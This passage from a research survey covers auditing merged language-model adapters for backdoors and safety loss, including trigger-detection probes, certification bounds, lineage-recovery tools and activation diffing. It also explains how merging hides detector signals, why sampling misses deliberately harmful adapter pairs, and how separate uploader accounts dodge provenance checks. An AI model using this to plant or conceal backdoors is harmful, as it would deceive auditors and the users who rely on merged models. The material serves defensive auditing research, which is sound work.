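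The cutoff from the small Qwen model also worked on the 7B model and on Llama without adjustment, which makes this detector more portable than the weight statistics. But the lists in those tests contained phrases close to the trigger. The two model families had also learned different triggers from the same training data. Qwen reacted to the name of the standard, and Llama to the common word at the start of the phrase, so an auditor would find it hard to predict which similar phrases belong on the list.

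The method was weak against a second, very different trigger when the probe list contained nothing similar to it. The gap was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the three affected adapters, compared with 0.029 for a clean one. The average rate did slightly better, with two of the three above the cutoff and one right at it. So a clean result on a probe list is evidence only about triggers that resemble something on the list.

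Lelle also tried two older methods on three clean and three affected adapters. A search for short phrases that flip the filter's answer separated the groups perfectly, although the planted behaviors were strong and therefore easy to detect. STRIP, which mixes extra text into the input and treats unusually steady answers as suspicious, ranked the adapters exactly backward because the clean ones gave steadier answers. Auditors who borrow a detector from another kind of model should first check its assumptions on examples they know to be clean or affected.

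### Detection after the merge

Scanning weights is easiest before the merge, while each adapter is still a separate file. Lelle points out that weight-based detection is no longer available if someone has merged an adapter into the base model and its update can't be recovered. If the base model is public and the merge contains only that adapter, subtracting the base weights recovers the update, apart from rounding. With several components, the subtraction recovers only their weighted sum, which also limits comparisons with audited parents.

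The weighted sum can hide the signs that a scanner looks for. For example, the update with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1 could be averaged with three clean updates that each have singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2. If the four updates act along separate directions, the merged update has 16 singular values, and the largest, 1.25, is about 16% of their sum. The largest value's share was 62.5% in the original update and 25% in each clean one. A cutoff based on separate adapters would therefore let the merge through, whether or not the trigger still worked. Size statistics have the same problem because they scale with the coefficients. In *BadMerging*, existing detection tools failed on both the merged image classifiers and the affected components.

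An auditor can run probe prompts on any merged model without having the separate update. But Lelle's version relies on a task with only two answers, where the auditor knows which wrong answer to count. For a merged chat model, the auditor would also have to guess what the planted behavior looks like.

Scanning every component before the merge doesn't fully solve the problem either. Lelle's probes correctly passed an adapter whose planted behavior was too weak to work on its own. But a coefficient above 1, or a similar planted change in another component, could strengthen such a behavior until it works, as Pawlak and colleagues observed in image models.

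## Can an audit of the components certify the combined model?

No method available today lets an auditor certify a merged model from tests of its parts alone. A certificate would be a justified claim that every combination in some group has a property, such as a harmful-response rate below 5%. An auditor could try to justify that claim by testing every combination, by testing a random sample of combinations, or by proving that weight changes below a certain size can't break the property. The first two methods require running combined models, and the third requires a size limit that nobody has established for a large language model.

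### Testing every combination

A collection of $n$ adapters contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. Suppose that a short refusal test takes one minute per combination on one machine (an invented figure).

| Adapters | Pairs | Triples | Time for all pairs | Time for all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.4 days | 112 days |
| 958 | 458,403 | 146,077,756 | 318 days | 278 years |
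| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 | 95 years | 317,000 years |

The middle row uses the size of the pool that Liu and colleagues merged. A company with 1,000 machines could test every pair among 10,000 adapters in about 35 days, but testing every triple would take 317 years. Each new adapter adds 10,000 pairs and about 50 million triples to test.

These counts assume that every adapter has one fixed coefficient. With five possible coefficients for each adapter, the 10,000 adapters give 1.25 billion configurations of two and about 21 trillion of three. Testing a grid of coefficients also leaves the values between grid points untested, and Li and colleagues measured harmful-response rates that rose sharply within a narrow range of coefficients.

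The right range of coefficients to test isn't obvious either. Aharon and colleagues searched for the best coefficient for each of their four adapters, with four candidate values per adapter. They varied one adapter at a time instead of trying all 256 combinations. The search gave the math adapter a coefficient of −0.5, which an auditor who tested only positive values would have missed. This setting gained 8.5 points on the small sample of math problems used for the search. On the full tests, it beat plain addition but not the simpler recipe of halving every update.

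Testing every combination makes sense for a closed collection, such as the 20 adapters a company has approved for internal use, which form only 190 pairs. Even then, the tests won't cover every prompt, so they could miss a hidden trigger.

### Testing a random sample

Sampling avoids the counting problem. If a share $p$ of all pairs is harmful, the chance that $n$ random pairs include none of them is

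$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the pairs are harmful, the probability that 300 random pairs include no harmful ones is $(1 - 0.01)^{300}$, or 4.9%. An auditor who tests 300 random pairs and finds no failures can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the pairs are harmful. With no failures in $n$ tests, this limit is approximately $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. If one of the 300 pairs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

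The number of pairs an auditor must test hardly depends on the size of the collection, so the method is practical even for large collections. But a one percent limit on the share of harmful models still allows almost 500,000 of them among 49,995,000 pairs. The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. A random draw is as likely to pick an obscure adapter as a popular one, and people don't choose adapters that way, so the limit may not hold for the combinations they use.

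Sampling is a poor defense against a pair designed to be harmful together. If only one of the collection's 49,995,000 pairs is harmful in this way, a sample of 300 has about a 6 in a million chance of including it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to test 47.5 million pairs.

The statistical statement would still be true, since one bad pair in 50 million is far below 1%, but it would not measure the risk from a pair designed to do harm. Accidental failures do harm roughly in proportion to how common they are. Someone who designs a harmful pair can persuade people to use it, so the pair's share of the collection is a poor guide to how many people will encounter it.

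An auditor can do better by sampling from the combinations that people run. If the designed pair made up one in every 1,000 combinations in use, 300 draws from the usage records would have a 26% chance of including it, and 3,000 draws would have a 95% chance. A company that serves adapters could keep these records. A public site generally can't see what people merge on their own computers, and a pair aimed at one victim would be rare in any records.

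### Proving a margin of safety

A mathematical certificate could cover designed combinations too. Suppose that a score $S$ measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and that an auditor requires it to stay above some minimum. The base model's margin $m$ is its score minus that minimum. If the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of weight change, then a merge keeps the property whenever

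$$\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\,\tau_i \Big\rVert < \frac{m}{L}$$

The left side is the length of the total change to the weights. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.

Component audits would be enough for this certificate. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so the auditor needs only the length of each update, the coefficients, and the base model's $m$ and $L$. The auditor doesn't have to run the merged model, and the certificate would hold regardless of who made the adapters or why.

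In a hypothetical example, the base model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the auditor requires 80%, and $L$ is 0.05 per unit. The margin is 0.15, so any total change shorter than 0.15/0.05 = 3 is safe. Adapters A, B and C have lengths of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.5. A and B together can't exceed 2.3, so they pass. All three could reach 3.8 if they pointed the same way, so their separate lengths can't certify the merge. If the auditor computes the actual sum and finds that the three updates are at right angles to each other, the total length is only 2.2 and the merge passes. A merge with a total length above 3 might still be safe, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

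The difficulty is $L$, which must hold for weight changes in every direction, including the most damaging one. When a model always picks the most likely next word, an arbitrarily small weight change can also tip a near tie and turn a refusal into an answer. On a test of 500 requests, one changed response moves the score by 0.2 percentage points, and no finite $L$ can bound such a jump.

Several recent papers use this kind of bound but leave $L$ unmeasured or assume that it exists. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a local $L$ exists around the safety-trained model and bounds the loss of safety by $L$ times the size of the weight change. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that pulls the weights back toward their starting values. They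 caution that limiting how far the weights move limits the rate of unsafe answers only if $L$ is known, and they did not estimate it.

Another approach replaces slope with curvature. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) assumes that safety training has reached a point where its loss is level in every direction, so that small changes do damage only through the curve of the surface. The safe distance is then

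$$\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

where $m$ is now the gap between the current loss and the highest tolerable loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature. With an invented gap of 0.15 and curvature of 30, the distance is 0.1. The derivation drops the higher-order terms, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee. It also concerns the training loss, and a low loss doesn't fix the number of harmful requests that a model will answer.

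There is some direct evidence that small changes to a model's weights can cause large changes in its behavior. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that standard safety training can remain fragile under random weight noise and quantization.

### The certified distance for one language model

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, give what seems to be the only certified bound on weight changes for a language model. They borrowed a technique called randomized smoothing. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and takes the average score over many noisy copies. This average can't jump, because a small shift of the weights barely changes the range of copies that enter it. For a score between 0 and 1, it satisfies

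$$L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

no matter how erratic the original model is. Chen and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with $\sigma = 0.003$ and established that its average safety score on AdvBench was at least 0.9. With that noise level, $L$ is 133 per unit, so the bound allows the score to fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.0075.

They also use a sharper formula, in which a model with average score $p$ still scores at least

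$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

after a weight change of length $d$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Starting from 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.83 at a distance of 0.001, 0.73 at 0.002 and 0.5 at 0.0038.

Chen and colleagues list the guaranteed distance as 0.01, which looks optimistic. At that distance, the formula guarantees a score of only 0.02 for a model that starts at 0.9. The model would need an average score of about 0.9996 for the formula to guarantee a score above one half. Even 0.01 is tiny compared with real updates. This comparison is rough because the adapter lengths in this table come from Aharon and colleagues and apply to a Llama model of similar size.

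| Weight change | Length |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed distance for Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 |
| Public Llama adapter that did almost nothing | 0.02 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on harmful data at a very low learning rate | 0.071 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, at a low learning rate | 0.25 |
| The same with a higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Four Llama adapters that passed the provenance checks | 1.07–16.62 |
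| Qwen's instruction-tuned model compared with its untuned one | 25.98 |
| Qwen's official long-context version | 152.06 |
| Random noise with $\sigma = 0.003$ | 251 |

Even an adapter with almost no effect moves the model's weights twice the certified distance. To guarantee a score of 0.5 after adding the smallest of the four useful adapters, a model starting at 0.9 would need to tolerate noise of about 0.83 per weight, roughly 280 times the noise used in the test. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by more than 0.002.

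The distance is so short because it has to cover the worst direction. Chen and colleagues found that random noise of length 251 left Qwen's refusals nearly intact, while the smallest step they tried in the worst direction destroyed its safety and every other ability they measured. Real fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Moving the weights toward the official long-context version preserved safety about as well as random noise did. Moving them toward a fine-tune on harmful data made refusals collapse quickly, while math, coding and general knowledge survived.

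They argue that fine-tunes usually have far more room than the guarantee suggests, because ordinary ones don't follow the worst direction. This seems right for adapters made in good faith. But a certificate is most valuable against adapters designed to cause harm, and their designers can look for a damaging direction.

The guarantee also covers only the average of noisy copies, whereas an operator normally runs one model without added noise. The paper gives another inequality for a single noisy copy, but it includes the $L$ of the original, unsmoothed score, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

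Larger models or better training could lengthen the certified distance. Qwen's 32-billion-weight model tolerates nearly twice as much noise as its 7-billion-weight one. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights, which made it more tolerant of both noise and later fine-tuning. But doubling the tolerable noise only doubles the certified distance, and the distance to real adapters is hundreds of times larger.

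Other certificates for language models cover changes to the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) defines its certified radius as the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that someone can edit without changing a safety classifier's decision. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average radius of 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o. These bounds assume fixed weights, so they don't cover the changes a merge makes.

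### The theorem that safety is non-compositional

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that two agents (AI systems that act through tools) can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. This result seemed to rule out certifying any combined system from its components.

The proof treats an agent as a set of capabilities, meaning things it can do. Rules state which capabilities jointly produce others. The closure of a set, written $\mathrm{cl}$, is everything that its members can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, with $f$ forbidden, and one rule, which is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. Then

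$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

For example, $u_1$ could be reading customer records, $u_2$ sending messages outside the company, and $f$ leaking the records. The failure needs a rule with at least two preconditions, because if every rule had just one, the pair could reach only what one agent or the other could reach alone.

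Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper adds evidence that joint preconditions are common. Of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems use several tools, taken from two public collections, 42.6% contained at least one. This doesn't show that any of them led to harm.

The theorem is about sets of capabilities, where a new capability never removes an old one, so every part of a safe set is safe. Weights are different because one update can undo the effect of another, so a safe combination doesn't show that its parts are safe. In Ding's experiment, the math adapter canceled the rise in harmful responses that the coding adapter had caused. Without such cancellation, a single clean test of ten stacked adapters would clear all 45 pairs in the stack, and in principle about 1.1 million such tests could cover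 the 49,995,000 pairs.

The theorem shows that A and B can each pass an audit and still fail when combined, and the experiments on adapters and merged models show that this also happens with weights. Spera also claims that any architecture that checks components separately "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety", but the proof doesn't establish this. It shows that some pairs of safe sets have an unsafe union, but doesn't settle whether fuller information about each component could identify those pairs.

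Spera's paper contains a way to do this when the auditor knows all the rules. The auditor lists every set of capabilities that is unsafe but becomes safe if any one member is removed. A combination is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets, so once the list exists, the auditor needs to know only each component's capabilities. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is computationally hard (coNP-complete). This looks like a mistake, since an auditor can run the paper's own fast closure procedure on the set and then again with each member removed. A greater difficulty is that the list can be exponentially long. The method can't be applied to adapters because nobody knows the rules. Ding's style and math adapters jointly weakened refusals, and an auditor could learn that rule only by testing them together.

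### Contracts between components

Software engineers also need to combine parts that different people have checked, and their standard method is to give each module a contract. The contract states what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Two modules fit together if each one's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, demonstrate this with a hash map, a structure for looking up stored values by key. One module is written in C and the other in Owlang, a small language modeled on Rust. The C module keeps an array of ten buckets and calls an Owlang function to find which bucket a key belongs in. The function divides the key by the number of buckets and returns the remainder.

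The function's contract assumes that the number of buckets isn't zero, since dividing by zero is an error, and guarantees a result smaller than that number. The C module always passes ten, which satisfies the assumption, and the guarantee ensures that the module never reads past the end of its array. Wu and colleagues verified each module separately, compiled both, and gave a computer-checked proof that the linked program is safe.

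The result doesn't contradict Spera, who had already noted that contracts check a fixed combination against a property chosen beforehand, while his framework maps everything that a growing set of capabilities might reach. He also points out, correctly, that neither component in his counterexample breaks its guarantee, but a good contract could still catch the problem. If the agent that sends messages had a contract assuming that it never receives customer records, the combination would fail the check before anyone ran it, though somebody would have to foresee the danger and write that assumption into the contract.

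A contract for an adapter might look like this:

- **Assumptions:** the base model has a particular hash, the adapter's coefficient is between 0 and 1, and all other updates in the merge have a combined length of at most 2.
- **Guarantees:** the adapter's own update has a length of at most 1.5, and the model's harmful-response rate on a named test, scored by a named judge, stays below 5%.

The audit items about files are easy to check, and they combine reliably. The merged update's length is at most the sum of the individual updates' lengths, and its rank is at most the sum of their ranks. It changes only layers that at least one of them changes.

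The guarantee about behavior is the hard one to verify because it has to hold alongside any other updates of combined length up to 2, and there are infinitely many of those. Testing the adapter with 50 of them covers only those 50, and a proof would again need the unknown $L$. A contract that covered only a list of approved updates could be checked, but only by testing the combinations.

Modules in a program interact only where one calls another, and the programmer can specify what passes between them. Adapters have no such boundary, because they change the same matrices and each layer passes its altered output to the next. The closest equivalent to an ideal contract between modules is weight disentanglement, where each update affects only its own task. Ding's coding adapter did not meet this condition.

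A contract that covers the whole model may be more practical. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. A vision model that reports a pedestrian would also have to report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its reports are reliable. The paper describes such contracts as documentation of what a component should do, not as guarantees in themselves. A monitor would check the system while it runs, and a simpler, verified controller would take over if something went wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose this design partly because formal verification scales poorly to large models.

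For a merged chat model, the equivalent would be a separate filter that checks each answer and blocks harmful ones. The filter would treat the merged model as a single untrusted part, however many components it has. This is probably better engineering than waiting for a proof about weights, but somebody has to measure the filter's error rate on the merged model's answers.

### What component audits are still good for

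If a component fails its audit, that is usually reason enough to leave it out. An auditor can reject an adapter if its file hash matches a known harmful upload, if its base model doesn't match, or if the adapter by itself makes the model comply with harmful requests. Another adapter might cancel the damage, but nobody should count on that. Aharon and colleagues call their own provenance checks "necessary but not sufficient", and the same is true of component audits in general.

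Excluding adapters also removes a larger share of the pairs than of the adapters, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of adapters. In the sample of 80 adapters from the earlier section, 7.5% passed the checks for the model in question. If the same share of 10,000 adapters passed, 750 would remain, with 280,875 pairs instead of 49,995,000 and 70 million triples instead of 167 billion. At one minute per test, a single machine could test the remaining pairs in about 195 days.

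Component audits can also help auditors choose which of the remaining combinations to test. If two adapters each raise the harmful-response rate by 3 points, adding the effects gives a predicted increase of 6 points, and an auditor can start with the pairs whose predicted total comes closest to the limit. Large weight updates are also worth testing early, especially on a base model whose refusals break down after small weight changes.

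Ranking by separate scores would have put Ding's style and math adapters near the bottom of the list. Records of who made the adapters are more useful. If 2,000 people uploaded five adapters each, only 20,000 pairs, or 0.04% of the total, would share an uploader, and one machine could test them in two weeks. Someone could evade this check by using two accounts, but would then have to persuade people to combine adapters from apparently unrelated uploaders.

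It is also worth reserving part of the testing budget for randomly chosen pairs, regardless of their components' scores. Only these random tests can be used to estimate the failure rate of the whole collection, because the other tests are deliberately unrepresentative.

When a combination fails, the component results help to locate the cause. The auditor can remove one adapter at a time and repeat the test. If removing either adapter A or adapter B makes the problem disappear, although each passes alone, the problem comes from combining them. A blocklist of single adapters cannot record this, so auditors need one that can also list combinations.

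## What can be learned by comparing a merged model with its audited parents?

An auditor who has a merged model's parents can check whether the model was made the way its uploader claims, and can search for behavior that none of the parents shows. Both are forms of differencing, which means auditing a model by comparing its weights, activations or outputs with those of a model already examined. Checking the uploader's claim works well for merges that are plain weighted sums. Tools for finding new behavior exist, but researchers don't seem to have tried them on merged models.

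### Checking a declared recipe

Suppose an uploader names a base model, two parents and two coefficients. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the merged model's to get the total change, and then subtracts the change that the recipe predicts:

$$r = (\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) - \sum_i c_i\,\tau_i$$

If the recipe is accurate and the merge is a plain weighted sum, the remainder $r$ is zero apart from rounding.

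Suppose a merged model has three weights, its parents' updates are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and the uploader declares coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. The predicted change is then (1, 1, 1). If the observed change is (1, 1, 1.6), the declared merge leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.6), which has length 0.6.

The uploader may simply have misreported the coefficients. To test this, the auditor can look for the coefficients that leave the shortest possible remainder, a method called least squares. The shortest remainder is at right angles to both updates, which gives two equations:

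$$5c_1 + c_2 = 3.6, \qquad c_1 + 5c_2 = 3.6$$

The best-fitting coefficients, 0.6 and 0.6, predict (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) and leave a residual of (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.49. Since even the best fit leaves a residual, a plain weighted sum of these two parents can't have produced this model. Someone made an undeclared change, such as adding a third component, fine-tuning the model after the merge, or using a different version of one parent.

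The fitted coefficients may differ from the ones the uploader used. If the uploader merged the parents at 0.5 and 0.5 and then added 0.6 to the third weight, least squares would assign part of that addition to the parents. An extra change of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) would leave no remainder, because it equals the sum of a tenth of each parent's update. The auditor would see only that the fitted coefficients were 0.6 instead of the declared 0.5, so it helps to compare the coefficients as well as measure the remainder.

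The remainder is itself an update, so the auditor can add it by itself to the base model and test the result. Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen showed that the direction of a change also matters, so the remainder's length is a poor guide to harm.

The same algebra can recover a missing parent. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, a 2026 paper, sets out the formula for a merge whose base model, coefficients and other parents are all known. In terms of updates, it is

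$$\tau_t = \frac{1}{c_t}\Big(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{base}} - \sum_{i \neq t} c_i\,\tau_i\Big)$$

If the second parent in the example were missing, the formula would give its update as (0, 2, 2.2). An auditor who later found a public file with the update (0, 2, 1) would know that this file wasn't the one used in the merge. Dividing by the coefficient also magnifies errors, so the update recovered for a parent with a coefficient of 0.1 has ten times the rounding error. If two parents are missing, the auditor can recover only their weighted sum.

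### Reading a recipe from samples

The full check needs every model file, and a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes. modelDNA, the July 2026 tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, needs far less data:

1. It reads the index at the start of each model file, which lists the name, size and position of every weight matrix, and then downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of selected pieces. This takes about two minutes and no graphics card.
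2. From each matrix it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 neighboring weights. The positions depend on the matrix's role, layer and size but not on its contents, so the tool samples the same positions in every model of the same shape.
3. It adds three coarser measurements, namely the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale and shift values between layers, and the largest singular values of some matrices. The resulting fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes.
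4. It compares the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known base models and combines the similarities into a probability of descent from each one. A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and one between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive.
5. If the user names candidate parents for a merge, it estimates their coefficients.

The last step works because a weighted sum treats every weight separately. The sampled weights of the merged model are therefore the same weighted sum of the parents' sampled weights. Fitting the raw weights directly fails, because fine-tunes of one base model are almost identical (their cosines are 0.99 or higher) and many different coefficients fit nearly as well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the coefficients, including the base model's, to add up to 1. This is the same as subtracting the base model from everything first:

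$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here $y$, $x_0$ and $x_i$ are the samples from the merged model, the base model and parent $i$. The fit now uses the updates, which usually point in very different directions, as in the three-weight example.

To test the lineage step, Bin Adil and Aamir used 15 public models whose makers had documented the parent. The tool found the right parent for all 13 models in the scored set. None of 107 wrong pairings reached 0.90, but with a sample that size the true error rate could still be almost 3%. The highest-scoring wrong pairing reached 0.66, enough to count as suggestive, although they describe that range as empty.

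They left out wrong parents from the same family as the true parent, such as version 0.3 of Mistral-7B in place of version 0.1, because those models are related. Auditors often need to tell such versions apart, since an audit of one doesn't cover the other.

The tool correctly identified the parent of a Llama 2 fine-tune but mislabeled the model as a quantized copy, because the fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. An auditor who trusted that label might assume that the model behaves like its parent.

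### Merges with published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tried the coefficient estimates on three public models with documented ancestry. To decide whether a model is a merge, the tool measures the share of the best single parent's fitting error that disappears when it fits a mixture instead. The table includes this share.

| Model | Documented origin | Estimated coefficients | Error removed | Label |
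|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | SLERP of two Mistral fine-tunes, with coefficients that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | 78% | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE-TIES of three fine-tunes, with coefficients 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 21.9% | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | About 0% | Single parent |

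For NeuralPipe, the tool also estimated the coefficients layer by layer. Its estimates correlated with the published curves at 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents were almost identical, so no method could have separated their shares.

Adding a second parent to the fit removes nearly all of the error for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge that was later fine-tuned. It also removes about 25% for an ordinary fine-tune, because even an irrelevant second parent fits a little of the noise. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set the cutoff at 30%. Monarch fell below that cutoff, although its estimated coefficients were within 0.011 of the correct values.

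The estimates also depend on which candidate parents are listed. When AlphaMonarch's true parent was missing from the list, the tool spread the coefficients over more distant ancestors and gave one of them 0.44. These coefficients reflect shared ancestry, but a reader could easily mistake them for the proportions used in the merge.

The test covered only three merges, and none contained a known undeclared change, so the results don't show how small a change the tool could detect. The samples cover only about 3% of the weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. That is plenty for estimating coefficients but too little to rule out changes elsewhere, so an auditor would have to compare the full files to do that.

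### The cost of a false accusation

Bin Adil and Aamir write that a false accusation is the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. People argued about the number for days before someone showed it next to the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

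modelDNA therefore prints that background range next to every score, and its reports say only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from X". When it can't compute one of its measurements, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so the gap never counts as evidence of descent. It flags a contradiction only if the uploader named a parent and the weights clearly disagree, never because the entry is missing.

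These are good rules for public disputes, but in a safety audit, overlooking a component can be worse than following a false lead. An auditor should therefore look at the fitted coefficients even when the label is "ambiguous".

### Why TIES and DARE resist recovery

Averages and added updates are exact weighted sums, and SLERP is very close to a weighted sum when the parents are nearly aligned. TIES decides separately for each weight which changes to keep, so no single coefficient per parent describes the result. In the toy model from the first section, TIES changed the three weights by (0.40, 0.30, −0.30), with a coefficient of 1. Fitting that merge by least squares gives coefficients of 1.14 for fine-tune A and 0.64 for fine-tune B, and leaves a remainder of 0.15, about a quarter of the total change. Nobody had tampered with the merge, so an auditor who treated every remainder as a sign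 of undeclared work would have wrongly accused the uploader.

DARE adds random noise, because dropping some changes and enlarging the rest moves individual weights away from the average change. If $p$ is the share dropped, the typical length of this noise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\lVert\tau\rVert$$

Monarch's recipe keeps 60% of the changes, so $p$ is 0.4 and the noise is about 0.8 times as long as the update. With $p = 0.9$, a setting that Yu and colleagues used, the noise would be three times as long as the update.

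The coefficients are still estimated well because random errors largely cancel over hundreds of thousands of sampled weights. But the noise from DARE can hide an undeclared change. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest telling the two apart by their patterns, since DARE's noise consists of a few large deviations that follow the parents' own changes, while later fine-tuning leaves a different pattern. They haven't built this check into the tool yet.

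A better method is to rebuild the merge from its published settings and compare the rebuilt file with the released one, weight by weight. For DARE, those settings have to include the random seed.

### Which model came first?

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors a way to tell which of two related, undocumented models is the original, using a third model from the same family. If a parent is at (0, 0) and two of its fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. Of any two related models, the one with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

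In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, the rule picked the parent 95.3% of the time with one extra model per decision. The rule from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, which relies on how heavy the tails of the weight distribution are, picked it 74.4% of the time. The parent labels came from Hugging Face's unverified model pages, so some may be wrong.

The rule also placed TIES and SLERP merges after their shared base model in 96% to 97% of decisions. Li, Zeng and colleagues didn't try to identify the merged parents, and their rule would probably fail between a merge and one of its own parents. If the merge is the average of A and B, the two parents lie in exactly opposite directions from it, so the cosine is −1. The merge and B lie in the same direction from A, so the cosine measured from A is 1. The rule would therefore classify the merge as the parent of A. An auditor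 could still use the cosine to detect merges, because a value close to −1 suggests that the model it is measured from is a blend of the other two.

Other methods test whether models are related by comparing how they process text or what they produce. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares attention patterns, and its tests include merges made with eight recipes, among them combinations of TIES and DARE. Such similarity scores can show that a merge is related to a model, but they don't give the merge coefficients.

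In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) test models using only the pictures that an image service returns. With five adapters and five unrelated models, their test separated the unmodified base model from its adapted versions perfectly (AUC 1.000), and separated the whole family from unrelated models less well (0.855). The test was somewhat sensitive to the adapter's coefficient, which could be a problem for merges because they often use coefficients well below 1.

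### Finding changed behavior from activations

Lineage tools compare models to establish ancestry. Other tools compare a fine-tuned model with its original to find out what the fine-tuning taught it. These are useful because the auditor doesn't have to know what to look for. As Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out, human-written benchmarks test only for risks that someone has already thought of.

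Activations are the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, subtracted one model's from the other's, and averaged the differences across samples. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to that subject.

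The Activation Difference Lens makes the difference between two models' activations readable in two ways. It translates the difference into words the model associates with it, and it adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only number sequences. With the enlarged difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

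Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models with planted false facts, harmful advice or other hidden training goals. They gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five questions to the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent identified at least the broad goal for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no lens results. On specific details, the agent with the lens results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

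The traces fade quickly when the training data is more varied. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts training text weakened them considerably, and with equal parts no agent reached a passing average. General chat training left little or no trace. In an alignment blog post about a related method, OpenAI also expects activation differences to find fewer of the features that cause a behavior after broader fine-tuning.

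One experiment by Minder and colleagues is encouraging for merges. They compared some models with the untuned version instead of the chat version, so the difference included all of chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent did about as well as it did with the chat version. A trace can therefore remain detectable alongside another large update, at least at full strength. Averaging two parents would roughly halve its strength.

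### Amplifying and listing changes in the output

Before it picks the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) enlarges the difference between the scores before and after training:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

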